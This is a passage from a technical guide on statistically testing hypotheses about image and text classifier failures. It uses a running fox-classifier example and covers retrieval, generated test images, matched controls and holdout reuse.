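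The alternative version uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another on a scale from −1 to 1. It keeps a hypothesis if the correlation is at least 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.05. This standard is hard to meet when failures are mild. If each photo is marked only right or wrong and the error rate is 18%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.67, even if the misread photos have all the highest scores.

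The default version computes no p-value and doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. The 0.05 limit in the rank-correlation version applies to each hypothesis separately. Zhang and colleagues report that this version's results stayed stable when they added the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is not part of the standard procedure.

On the researchers' benchmark, the slope and correlation versions separated real slices from false ones about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.77 and 0.78. But false discoveries are less likely on this benchmark than in practice, because the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer for every object outside the expert-defined slices. This removed most of the scattered errors that can make a harmless condition look bad.

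A high error rate can also occur without a rising trend. If the fox classifier errs on 30% of snow photos, regardless of snow depth, and on 10% of the rest, the trend among snow photos may be flat, and GH-ESD could reject the hypothesis even though the failure is serious. The group's hypothesis compares photos with and without snow, so the group needs to measure both error rates.

### How matching mistakes shrink a real difference

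Suppose the classifier errs on 30% of photos with snow and 10% of photos without it, a true difference of 20 points. The matcher is imperfect: only 70% of the photos it retrieves truly show snow, and 5% of the photos in the comparison set show snow too. The two measured error rates are then:

- retrieved photos: 0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 10% = 24%
- comparison photos: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%

The measured difference is 13 points. The same result follows directly from the two shares of correctly sorted photos:

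measured difference = (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) × 20 = 13 points

The factor in brackets is 1 with a perfect matcher. It is 0 if the retrieved photos contain no more snow than the comparison photos, and in that case collecting more photos will not reveal the failure.

Human checks of ASICS suggest how large this factor might be. When people chose which of two prompts fitted a category better, they agreed with the matcher 85% to 92% of the time. When they judged single prompts, which is closer to a matcher's task, they agreed 83% of the time. The matcher had accepted half of those single prompts and rejected the other half, so the two shares in the formula average 0.83. The factor is therefore about 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.66, and a 20-point difference would again appear as about 13 points.

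Mistakes in matching also reduce power. In the earlier example, a test on 100 snow photos had an 87% chance of confirming a failure that raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. If only 70 of the 100 photos show snow, the expected error rate falls to 17% and the chance of confirmation falls to about 65%.

If the group knows the two shares, it can reverse the calculation by dividing 13 by 0.65 to get 20 points. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) use a similar correction in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They label images with CLIP, have people check 60 samples per attribute to estimate how often the labels are right, and correct the error rates. They discard a slice if the factor is close to zero.

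With only 60 checks, the correction is rough. An estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true difference behind a measured 13 points could be from about 17 to 24 points. This range doesn't include any chance variation in the classifier's errors.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried the correction on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with human labels for attributes such as hats and beards. The classifier had to recognise that each photo showed a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels, 61% after correction and 69% with the human labels. Across the seven slices they list, the uncorrected rate was always too low, and the corrected rate was too high in six. They consider overestimates acceptable for safety work, but an audit meant to limit false discoveries should test the uncorrected difference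 and report the corrected one only as an estimate of size.

### How a matcher can create a difference from nothing

The calculation assumes that the matcher's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. Among photos that show snow, the classifier must do equally well on those the matcher accepts and those it rejects, and the same must hold among photos without snow. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption did not always hold in their experiments. Their full formula includes terms for the dependence, but they left those terms out in practice because estimating them takes too much human work.

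When the assumption fails, the measured difference can be entirely false. Suppose an archive contains 100 photos with snow and 1,900 without, and the fox classifier errs on exactly 10% of each. The matcher finds all the snow photos, but it also accepts some overexposed photos without snow, and overexposure also makes the fox classifier more likely to err. Among the photos without snow, the matcher wrongly accepts 19 of the 190 that the classifier got wrong, but only 24 of the 1,710 it got right.

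| | Photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly show snow | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Truly show no snow | 1,900 | 190 | 10% |
| Matcher says snow | 143 | 29 | 20.3% |
| Matcher says no snow | 1,857 | 171 | 9.2% |

The measured difference is 11 points, although snow has no effect. As before, 70% of the accepted photos show snow, so checking that share alone would not reveal the problem. A significance test would not reveal it either, because 29 errors in 143 photos have a p-value below 0.001 against a 10% baseline, and a larger archive would make the false result look even more certain. The matcher can also hide a real failure if it misses dark or blurred snow photos, since those may be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

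This can happen even if the matcher has no access to the classifier's output and internal features, because a separate model can have trouble with the same photos, as in the example. People should therefore check the matcher's decisions separately for photos the classifier got right and photos it got wrong. In the table, the matcher accepts 10% of the misclassified photos without snow but only 1.4% of the correctly classified ones. If the group sees such a gap, people should match the test photos by hand.

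### How the search method changes the verdict

Even when every retrieved photo matches, the photos may be unusually easy or difficult. Johnson and colleagues compared their model's accuracy on the 100 images closest to "a photo of [class]" with its accuracy on every image of that class. The retrieved images were easier in four of the five classes. For broccoli, accuracy was 88% on the retrieved images and 58% overall, perhaps because CLIP ranks clear views of the object higher.

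Suppose the model finds the broccoli in 60% of the photos that match some condition. That is 28 points below its rate on the retrieved broccoli photos, which passes the researchers' 20-point threshold, but slightly above its rate on all broccoli photos.

To offset this bias, the researchers also used CLIP to retrieve the comparison photos in their main analysis. They then repeated the analysis with two other methods. The table lists the results alongside the shares of correct hypotheses given earlier, with the same minimum of 15 matching images. PlaneSpot and Domino are the two algorithms that grouped the errors.

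| Source of the hypotheses | Main analysis: CLIP search for both sets | Same search, compared with the whole class | Search relative to the class name, compared with the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino came first under every method, so the ranking seems fairly dependable. The overall share is much less dependable, ranging from 37% to 68% for the same model and threshold. The search relative to the class name found more matching images than the ordinary search, and they were also harder. In the trial with five hypotheses, the model's accuracy on images that truly matched was 30% with this search and 47% with the ordinary one. Either figure may differ from the accuracy on all matching images.

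The fox group can avoid much of this problem by running the matcher on the whole archive, or on a large random part of it, and drawing 100 photos at random from the matches instead of taking the top of a ranked list. It should select the comparison photos at random in the same way.

Motion-triggered cameras often take several photos of one animal within seconds. A hundred snow photos might show only a dozen foxes, and if the classifier misses a fox once, it will probably miss it in the next photo too. Keeping one random photo from each visit shrinks the group but makes the remaining photos more independent of each other.

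### Web photos and deployment photos

If the archive contains only a few snow photos, the group can get many more from a web collection. Those photos show whether the classifier errs more on snow in pictures that people chose to put online, but the group's hypothesis is about photos from its own forest cameras.

People tend to publish clear photos in which the fox is large and easy to see. A forest camera also records tails leaving the frame and grey shapes in infrared light. Snow might hardly affect accuracy on the clear photos but lower it a lot on the poor ones, or the poor ones might already be so hard to classify that snow makes no difference. If the classifier was trained on web images, its training data may include some of the test photos.

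The source of the images can affect the failure rate even when the topics stay the same. Before Gao and colleagues retrained their classifier, it failed on 27% of LAION-5B images and 23% of Google Images results for their chosen topics. Both sets came from the web, and forest camera photos differ from them far more than they differ from each other. Matchers can also do worse on deployment photos. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP judged attributes such as age and gender well in celebrity portraits but less well in street scenes, where pedestrians were often dark or partly hidden. The group should therefore check its matcher on its own photos, even if it performed well on web images.

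Web photos are still useful for deciding which hypotheses to test further. If the classifier does much worse on web photos with snow than on similar web photos without it, the group has a good reason to collect more snow photos from its cameras next winter. Until it has tested the classifier on those photos, it should report the result as a failure on web photos. If the web photos show no difference, the classifier may still fail on snow photos from the forest.

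## Gathering generated examples

Some conditions are too rare to retrieve. If 3 photos in 1,000 show a half-hidden fox in snow at night, as estimated earlier, the conservation group would need an archive of more than 30,000 photos to find 100 of them. Other conditions always occur together. If every snow photo dates from winter, when foxes have thick coats, the group cannot tell from the archive whether the snow or the coat causes the errors. An image generator can separate the two by putting a thick-coated fox on green grass, or a fox in its thin summer coat on snow.

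The verifier can have a model create a new example from a description, such as "a red fox in snow, seen by a forest camera". The model can also edit one attribute of an existing example, for instance by replacing the grass under a real fox with snow. The edit should keep the fox, its pose and the light the same, so that they can't explain a new error. Generating from a description gives more variety, but the model fills in everything the description leaves out. Either method should produce what *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) calls a "counterfactual example", an image that shows the requested change and still contains the object as it appears in the original data.

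Language models can also suggest the rare conditions. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each class, and it suggested, for example, jungle canopies for a Siberian husky. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images with these backgrounds. The images were for retraining classifiers, not testing hypotheses. Few deployed classifiers will ever have to classify a husky in a jungle canopy, so the fox group should generate only conditions that its own cameras might record.

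### Writing tests for text classifiers

For text classifiers, a language model can write the examples itself. AdaTest, the system that Ribeiro and Lundberg presented in 2022, works on one topic at a time, such as statements about immigration. Each test consists of a text and the expected output, for example that a classifier of positive and negative sentiment should not label the text "negative". A round has four steps:

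1. AdaTest puts about seven existing tests into GPT-3's prompt. It favours tests that the classifier fails or nearly fails, and tends to place these last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
2. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. The classifier labels all the new texts, and AdaTest sorts the tests by how badly the classifier does on them.
4. The user reads the top few and keeps those that are valid and on topic. These can go into the next prompt.

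The failing tests thus guide the next round of suggestions. One user started from "This is not good", which the classifier gave a 0% chance of being positive. Three suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated positive with 94% confidence.

In one user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and a text-completion model. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write the tests or test templates. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a commercial toxicity classifier flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote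 every statement themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5. Current language models would probably write better tests than GPT-3 did.

Finding failures quickly doesn't mean that the failure rate is high. In an older set of tests on the same sentiment topics, the same commercial classifier had error rates of only 4% and 0%, yet the participants found many failures on those topics. This may be partly because the older tests were less varied. AdaTest, like AdaVision, also steers users towards failures, so the tests they keep can't be used to estimate an error rate. To test the hypothesis "it errs more on negated praise", the verifier should have a language model write new texts from that description alone, keep every valid one, and count both passes and failures.

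### Generating images from a description

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) first generated images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measured how often an ImageNet classifier failed on them. A captioning model then described the misclassified images. Each caption served as a failure hypothesis, which they tested by adding it to the prompt, generating new images and measuring the failure rate again. They also tested the sentences of a caption one by one to find the one that mattered. They ignored confusions between closely related classes.

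| Object | Words added to the prompt | Failure rate with the plain prompt | Failure rate with the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

The classifier mislabelled flies as bees 497 times as often in images of a fly on a flower as in images from the plain prompt. The ratio is so large because the mistake almost never happened with the plain prompt, where the researchers had to generate 1.4 million images to collect 20 examples of it. Even with flowers, the classifier made the mistake in fewer than 1 in 100 images.

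The search also missed a worse condition. When the researchers asked for Persian cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15%. Plain prompts probably produce few cats in snow, so the captioning model had few such failures to describe. A language model can propose "snow" from general knowledge, whether or not it appears in the generated images.

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) started from real photos and used generation only as a check. It tagged each photo and looked for combinations of tags on which a classifier's accuracy dropped. One classifier was right on 82% of fox photos but on only 48% of those with foxes in fields of dry grass. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and a generator fine-tuned on the classifier's own image collection made 50 images per caption. In the examples for bears, parrots and foxes, the classifier did worse on images from failure captions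 than on images from "success" captions, which described tag combinations on which it had been right every time. Because those combinations were unusually easy, the gap is probably larger than it would be between hard images and ordinary ones.

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) introduced MultiMon, a system that tests a whole category of failure by generating new instances of it. They applied it to CLIP's text encoder and to image generators, not to a classifier. A failure is a pair of sentences that differ in meaning but receive nearly the same embedding. GPT-4 read 150 such pairs and described the categories of failure it found, such as ignoring negation, then wrote 82 new pairs for each. Across three language models and two sentence collections, the researchers found 14 categories, and GPT-4 identified all of them.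 For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs failed.

Tong and colleagues then had image generators draw 100 of the new pairs and 100 comparison pairs, which GPT-4 had produced in the same way but starting from random sentences. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which set they came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the MultiMon pairs and about 20% of the comparison pairs. MultiMon's categories therefore account for about 60 percentage points of the 80% failure rate.

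### SAIA

Li and colleagues use an agent called SAIA to look for features that raise a model's score. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes short programs to carry out its experiments. It can look up the real photos that score highest, generate and edit images, have another model describe them, and read the score of each. For example, to test whether a model that detects suits depends on their colour, SAIA can recolour a suit in an existing image and compare the scores.

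After each conclusion, a self-check compares the scores of ten new images that have the attribute with those of ten that lack it. The prompts are meant to keep the attribute constant within each set and vary everything else. If the conclusion fails this check, the agent receives the images, prompts and scores, along with the ten highest-scoring real photos, for its next round. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

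To test whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a planted reliance on a known attribute, covering 18 types of reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. One bird model, for example, gives its full score only to birds on a beach. Some planted reliances go against what the agent would expect. For instance, one apron detector gives higher scores to aprons worn by men.

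The main measure was how well a description predicted which of 20 newly generated images would score high or low. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and scored nearly as high as the true description. They did better than descriptions from three simpler methods: reading only the top-scoring images, running an agent without the self-check, and running ten such agents and keeping the best result. The comparison with ten agents is the most informative because those runs also had ten chances to succeed by luck. The measure still favours SAIA somewhat, since it closely resembles the check that determines when the agent stops. But GPT-4, when shown the true description, also chose SAIA's description over the others' more than half the time.

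SAIA did less well when the planted reliance was weak or went against stereotype. It also had trouble with some of the ten extra models that relied on two attributes. It found both attributes in four of the five models that required both for a full score, but in only one of the five where either was enough. One model gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that it favored traditional park benches in natural settings. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute.

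### Checking what the image shows

A generated image may lack the requested attribute. The systems that Tong and colleagues tested in 2023 often mishandled negation, numbers and positions, so a request for "a fox in a clearing with no snow" could produce snow. Newer generators probably follow such prompts better, but it's still safer to ask for "a fox on green grass". The instructions for SAIA's editing tool similarly advise using "replace ... with" instead of "remove". The condition can also change when a language model turns tags into a caption. Rezaei and colleagues warn that the tag "white" may refer to the background or another object, while the model may write a caption about a white fox.

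To check generated images, the tester runs the matcher on all of them, with the same human review as for retrieved photos, and discards those that don't fit. SAIA has no fixed step of this kind, but its agent often detects bad images. When Li and colleagues replaced half of its prompts with empty text, so that the generator drew unrelated scenes, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and then ignored those images or changed its approach.

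The class label may also be wrong. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator produced the wrong object 1.45% of the time, even for unambiguous prompts. For example, one prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced the lemon but no visible saltshaker. The 1.45% error rate is higher than the failure rates for all three plain prompts in the table, though it would hardly matter if the classifier failed on 30% of images.

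Wrong labels do the most harm when they are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of generated foxes on both snow and grass, but 5% of the "snow" images and 1% of the "grass" images contain no fox. If the classifier correctly answers "no fox" for these, the verifier will count each one as an error. The measured rates will be 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% on snow and 0.99 × 10% + 1% = 10.9% on grass, a 3.6-point difference caused entirely by the wrong labels. A person should therefore label the images in both sets without seeing the prompt or the classifier's answer. Checking only the apparent errors is quicker, but it misses any wrong labels that the classifier agreed with.

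In text, the usual mistake is a wrong expectation. GPT-3 generated a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, and the user had to reject it. People can also disagree about expectations. In the toxicity study, participants wrote statements on behalf of both their own political side and the opposing one. When Ribeiro and Lundberg asked other raters whether they could see themselves posting the statements, the raters approved those written by someone from their own side about twice as often. Members of a group therefore need to check the tests about that group.

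Finally, the image may differ in more than the intended attribute. An editing model told to "make it winter" may also thicken the fox's coat, blur its outline and darken the sky. An image generated from scratch can have the same problem, because generators tend to draw certain things together. Li and colleagues found that the prompt "a person wearing a tie" almost always produced a man. SAIA needed more rounds for a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man when the generator mostly drew men, because few images showed the contrast between men and other wearers. For the fox group, "a fox in snow" may produce many white Arctic foxes.

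To catch such changes, someone should count and compare other features in a sample from each set, such as coat colour, the fox's size in the frame and the time of day. The prompts can then hold constant any that differ, for instance by specifying a red fox in daylight for both sets. For edited photos, the group can add a second edit that should be harmless, such as replacing the grass with fallen leaves. If that edit also produces many new errors, editing itself is part of the cause.

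### The matched control

Suppose the images pass all these checks, and the fox classifier is wrong on 30% of generated foxes in snow, compared with 10% of real photos. Snow may not explain the whole 20-point difference. The classifier may also make more errors on generated foxes because they have odd fur textures or unusual poses, or look unlike forest camera photos. The group therefore needs a matched control, a set of images from the same generator, with the same style of prompt and the same checks, that differs only in the condition. It generates foxes on grass, and the classifier is wrong on 22% of them.

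- generated foxes in snow against real photos: 30% − 10% = 20 points
- generated foxes in snow against generated foxes on grass: 30% − 22% = 8 points

The effect to report is 8 points. The other 12 points are the difference between generated foxes on grass and real photos, which the group would have found for almost any condition it generated. Some of that difference may not come from the generator, because every generated image shows a fox, while the 10% figure for real photos comes from a mix of photos with and without foxes.

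The comparison also affects how strong the evidence looks. With 100 images in each set, 30 errors against a fixed baseline of 10% would have a p-value below one in a million. But the 8-point difference between the two sets has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To detect a true difference of that size with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the group would need about 370 independent images in each set.

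Generated images can also be easier to classify than real ones. The classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in real ImageNet photos, but on less than 1% of the images generated from a plain prompt for each. They suggest that the generator produces more typical views of each object. If they had compared the 6.31% failure rate for generated crayfish in nets with the 18% for real crayfish, nets would have seemed to help the classifier. They avoided this by comparing generated images with each other.

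A matched control removes only the difficulty that both sets share. If the generator draws foxes on grass well but smears their legs into the snow, part of the 8 points still comes from the generator. Repeating the comparison with a second generator that doesn't share this weakness would help.

### Near copies from one prompt

Generating 370 images is easy, but they may contain much less information than 370 separate photos, because images from one prompt often share the same pose, distance and light. If the classifier misses one, it will probably miss many of the others, as it would with a burst of photos of one animal.

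The loss depends on m, the number of images per prompt, and on ρ, the correlation between the errors on two images from the same prompt. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the classifier gets either all of a prompt's images right or all of them wrong. A total of n images then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

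With ρ = 0.5, 100 images split evenly across ten prompts are equivalent to 100 / 5.5, or about 18, independent images. If all 100 come from a single prompt, they are equivalent to about two. If each comes from a different prompt, they count as 100 independent images, provided the prompts are not copies of one another.

SAIA uses ten different prompts for each set, so repetition is a smaller problem, but ten images is very few. PRIME's check uses 50 images per caption, enough to estimate the classifier's error rate on that caption fairly well, but another caption for the same tags might give a different rate. GPT-4 wrote MultiMon's 82 pairs per category in response to two requests in one conversation, and it may have varied a few templates. MultiMon reports one success rate as 41% ± 5.5%, about the margin that 82 independent pairs would give. If many of the pairs are close variants, the true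 margin is wider.

The fox group can have a language model write several hundred scene descriptions that don't mention the ground. The group can then remove near-duplicates and make two versions of each remaining description, one with snow and one with grass. Generating one image from each version gives several hundred matched pairs. If the group generates several images per version, it should average their results and treat each scene as one observation.

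Even with different prompts, images from one generator all reflect its biases. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9 of 100 crayfish images generated from a plain prompt, though about one in 10,000 crayfish in nature is blue. More prompts won't necessarily correct such a bias, which is another reason to try a second generator.

### Whether the failures recur on real images

Wiles and colleagues repeated two of their three findings, those for the fly and the crayfish, on images from other sources because these had the highest failure rates. With 30 images per prompt from the generator DALL-E 2, the classifier labelled 9 of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the plain flies. With Stable Diffusion, adding nets raised the number of failures for crayfish from 4 to 16, but adding flowers raised it for flies only from 1 to 2.

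They then took 30 real photos for each search from Google Images. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. If nets made no difference, all four crayfish mistakes would still fall among the net photos about 6% of the time. The equivalent chance for the two fly mistakes is 25%.

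Li and colleagues checked five of SAIA's findings on real images. The findings included that CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and that the object detector YOLOv8 gave higher scores to pedestrians at crosswalks. They selected images with and without each attribute and compared the average scores. The table gives the average score with the attribute minus the average score without it.

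| Model and object | Difference on generated images | Difference on real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All five differences have the same sign on real images, which is encouraging, but their sizes changed a great deal. The differences for CLIP shrank, in one case to a sixth of the original size, while those for YOLOv8 doubled or grew fivefold. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so a difference of 0.01 could be noise. Some of the change may also come from the choice of real photos, because pedestrians at crosswalks may be closer to the camera than other pedestrians. These are also differences in scores, and they may not be large enough to cause errors.

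For PRIME, Rezaei and colleagues worked in the opposite order, finding their patterns on real photos first and then again on generated images. This suggests that generators can reproduce real difficulties, but it can't show what share of the failures found on generated images are absent from real ones. Estimating that share would require checking a whole list of such failures on real photos, including the weak ones, which none of these studies did.

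For the fox classifier, a confirmed difference of 8 points on generated images would be a good reason to collect real snow photos, but not an estimate of the effect of snow in real photos. Snow might also add 8 points to the error rate on real photos. It might instead raise that rate by about a third, as on generated images, from 10% to 14%, or it might make no difference.

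## Testing one hypothesis on data the proposer has not seen

When the conservation group tests its snow hypothesis on real photos from its own cameras, it can't use the ones whose errors suggested the hypothesis.

### Why the original errors are not evidence

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of photos whatever they show. The verifier looks at 20 independent slices of 50 photos and compares each with 150 photos outside it. The standard deviation of one error-rate difference is then

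√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/50 + 1/150)) = 4.9 percentage points

Most of the 20 differences will be within 5 points of zero, but the largest will average 9 to 10 points, even though the same difference measured on new photos would average zero.

This chance maximum is close to the cut-offs some systems use. Ghosh and colleagues require an error rate 10% above that of the class, and Repantis and colleagues require a difference of 10 points on their held-out examples. In the example above, at least one of the 20 harmless slices reaches a 10-point difference in about 45% of audits.

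Smaller slices make this worse. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) combines attributes such as background and lighting into slices, keeps those with at least ten images, and ranks them by the model's average performance. It reports about 500 error slices for CLIP. If a classifier errs on 10% of all images, a slice of ten has a 7% chance of containing three or more errors. Among 500 such slices, about 35 would show an error rate of 30% or higher by chance, and these would appear at the top of the ranking. The paper does note that results on larger slices are more likely to generalise.

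Repantis and colleagues give a real example of how much a selected difference can shrink on held-out data. They tested 34 properties of questions in a public benchmark for language models, and 20 showed a difference of at least 10 points in either direction. The error rate was 36 points lower for texts dense in names than for the rest (p = 0.008), but the gap was 5 points on held-out questions.

If the group had checked exactly 20 conditions, it could correct for 20 comparisons, but nobody can count the conditions that a language model might have named after reading the same errors. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this as an implicit multiple comparisons problem that ordinary significance levels do not account for. Testing on new photos solves the problem because a chance pattern in the old photos would recur only by chance. The group then needs to correct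 only for the hypotheses it tests on the new photos.

### Discovery and confirmation sets

Before the proposer sees any errors, the group should divide its labelled photos at random into a discovery set and a confirmation set. The proposer may read anything about the discovery photos, and the group may use them to screen and reword hypotheses. Only the verifier uses the confirmation photos, and only after the group has fixed the wording, the matching rules and the test.

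Repantis and colleagues also require that the errors the proposer reads come from outside both sets. Their discovery stage selects hypotheses with a statistical threshold, which would be invalid if the proposer had drawn the hypotheses from the same errors. The fox group needs just two sets because it uses the discovery set only to shorten its list.

Information can still leak from one set to the other, for example through near copies. A camera may take five photos of one fox, and a random split can put three in the discovery set and two in the confirmation set. If half of the confirmation photos are near copies of discovery photos and get the same result, then on average half of a 9-point difference that arose by chance in the discovery set will reappear in the confirmation set. The group should keep all photos from one visit in the same set. Assigning whole cameras to one set is safer,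 though it leaves fewer independent units.

The prompt can also leak information. If the verifier tells the proposer that snow had a 19% error rate on the confirmation set and fog had 9%, the proposer's next hypothesis will depend on those photos. Reporting only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" leaks less information, but still some.

People cause a similar leak when they reword a hypothesis after testing it. Suppose snow makes no difference, and someone divides the 100 snow photos into five groups of 20, such as deep snow, patchy snow and falling snow. There is a 51% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20% or more. Changing the matcher's threshold or removing "unfair" photos after seeing the errors has the same effect. For numerical conditions such as "long question", Repantis and colleagues avoided this by setting the cut-off at the median of the discovery examples,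 without using any errors, and keeping it unchanged for the held-out examples.

### Using the same confirmation set again

A loop that runs for many rounds soon uses up its confirmation photos, and reusing them can give misleading results. Dwork and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label in the training data and kept those whose correlation in the held-out data was also large enough and in the same direction. The analyst then combined these attributes into a classifier and measured its accuracy on the same held-out data. With 500 attributes, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

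The same thing can happen with fox photos. Suppose 20 harmless conditions each cover half of 1,000 confirmation photos. Every test will show a small difference in error rate in one direction or the other. If the proposer learns the directions of these differences, it can define a new slice of photos that fall on the worse side of more than half of the conditions. On the same 1,000 photos, this slice will typically have an error rate about 5 points above the rest and a p-value of about 0.002. On new photos, there would be no difference in error rate between the slice and the rest.

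Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that allows some reuse. The analyst can examine the training set freely, which here means the discovery set, but can learn about the confirmation set only through the algorithm. Each query asks for the average of a score between 0 and 1 over all photos. For example, a photo could score 1 if it was taken at night and the classifier misread it, and 0 otherwise. Thresholdout then takes these steps:

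1. It calculates the average score on each set.
2. It compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the discovery average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, Thresholdout returns the confirmation average with fresh noise added and reduces a fixed budget by one. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

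If misread night photos make up 12% of the discovery set and 11% of the confirmation set, Thresholdout will probably return 12%. If they make up only 6% of the confirmation set, Thresholdout will probably return a figure near 6%. Since 60% of photos are night photos, the error rate at night would then be about 10%, compared with 20% in the discovery set.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing any one confirmation photo hardly changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns very little about individual photos and can't fit new hypotheses to their quirks. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst could still find a useful classifier.

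A longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), gives the formal guarantee. The analyst chooses a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. If the confirmation set is a large enough independent random sample, then with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average, even if each query depends on earlier answers. The guarantee ends when the number of queries whose discovery average is off by more than τ/2 reaches the budget. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the confirmation set, but the budget can grow only almost quadratically. According to *The Generic Holdout*, which proposes an alternative, a data set without such protection supports roughly as many adaptive queries as it has examples.

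For a small audit, the guarantee requires too many photos. With 20 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% failure probability and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million confirmation photos. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for independent samples, gives 1,337 new photos per query, or about 27,000 in total. By these formulas, Thresholdout needs fewer photos only after about 3,000 queries. The theorem's bound is very conservative, and the simulations worked with 10,000 held-out examples. But the tolerance applies to the share of all photos, which makes estimates for rare conditions less accurate. If snow appears in 5% of photos, an error of 1 point in the answer becomes an error of 20 points in the error rate on snow. The fox group should collect new photos for each round.

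### Testing the snow hypothesis

The group has 100 snow photos and 400 photos without snow, all from the confirmation set. The classifier gets 19 of the snow photos and 40 of the others wrong, so the error rates are 19% and 10%. The earlier test compared the error rate on snow photos with a fixed 10% baseline. Here the group estimates the baseline from the 400 photos without snow, so the test must allow for chance variation in both error rates.

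If snow makes no difference, the best estimate of the common error rate is 59/500, or 11.8%. The z-score divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.19 − 0.10) / √(0.118 × 0.882 × (1/100 + 1/400)) = 0.09 / 0.036 = 2.5

The one-sided p-value is about 0.006, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 17 points.

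The z-test relies on a normal approximation. An exact test avoids this by comparing the observed result with what would happen if the 500 results were shuffled and 100 of them dealt at random to the snow group. If snow makes no difference and the photos are interchangeable, every deal is equally likely. The number of the 59 errors that land in the snow group then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. The probability of 19 or more is 0.013, twice the p-value from the z-test. Repantis and colleagues use the same distribution but count equally large differences in either direction, which gives 0.016 here. The fox group chose the direction of its test in advance, so it should use 0.013.

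When there are few errors, the choice between the z-test and the exact test can change the conclusion. If the classifier got 5 of 20 photos of a rare condition wrong and 40 of 400 others, the z-test would give a p-value of 0.017 and the exact test 0.051. Because the exact test takes a computer almost no time, the group can use it for every comparison of two error rates. For a measure without a simple formula, such as a difference in median confidence, the group can run a permutation test by shuffling the labels thousands of times and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

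Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, test slices of tabular data with the hypergeometric distribution. If a test set has N records, of which the model classifies K correctly, and a slice has n records, of which it classifies k correctly, then

p = sum of Pr(X = x | N, n, K) for x from 0 to k

They describe this as a comparison with the whole test set, but the calculation is the same as in the exact test against the rest, so the p-value for the snow photos is again 0.013.

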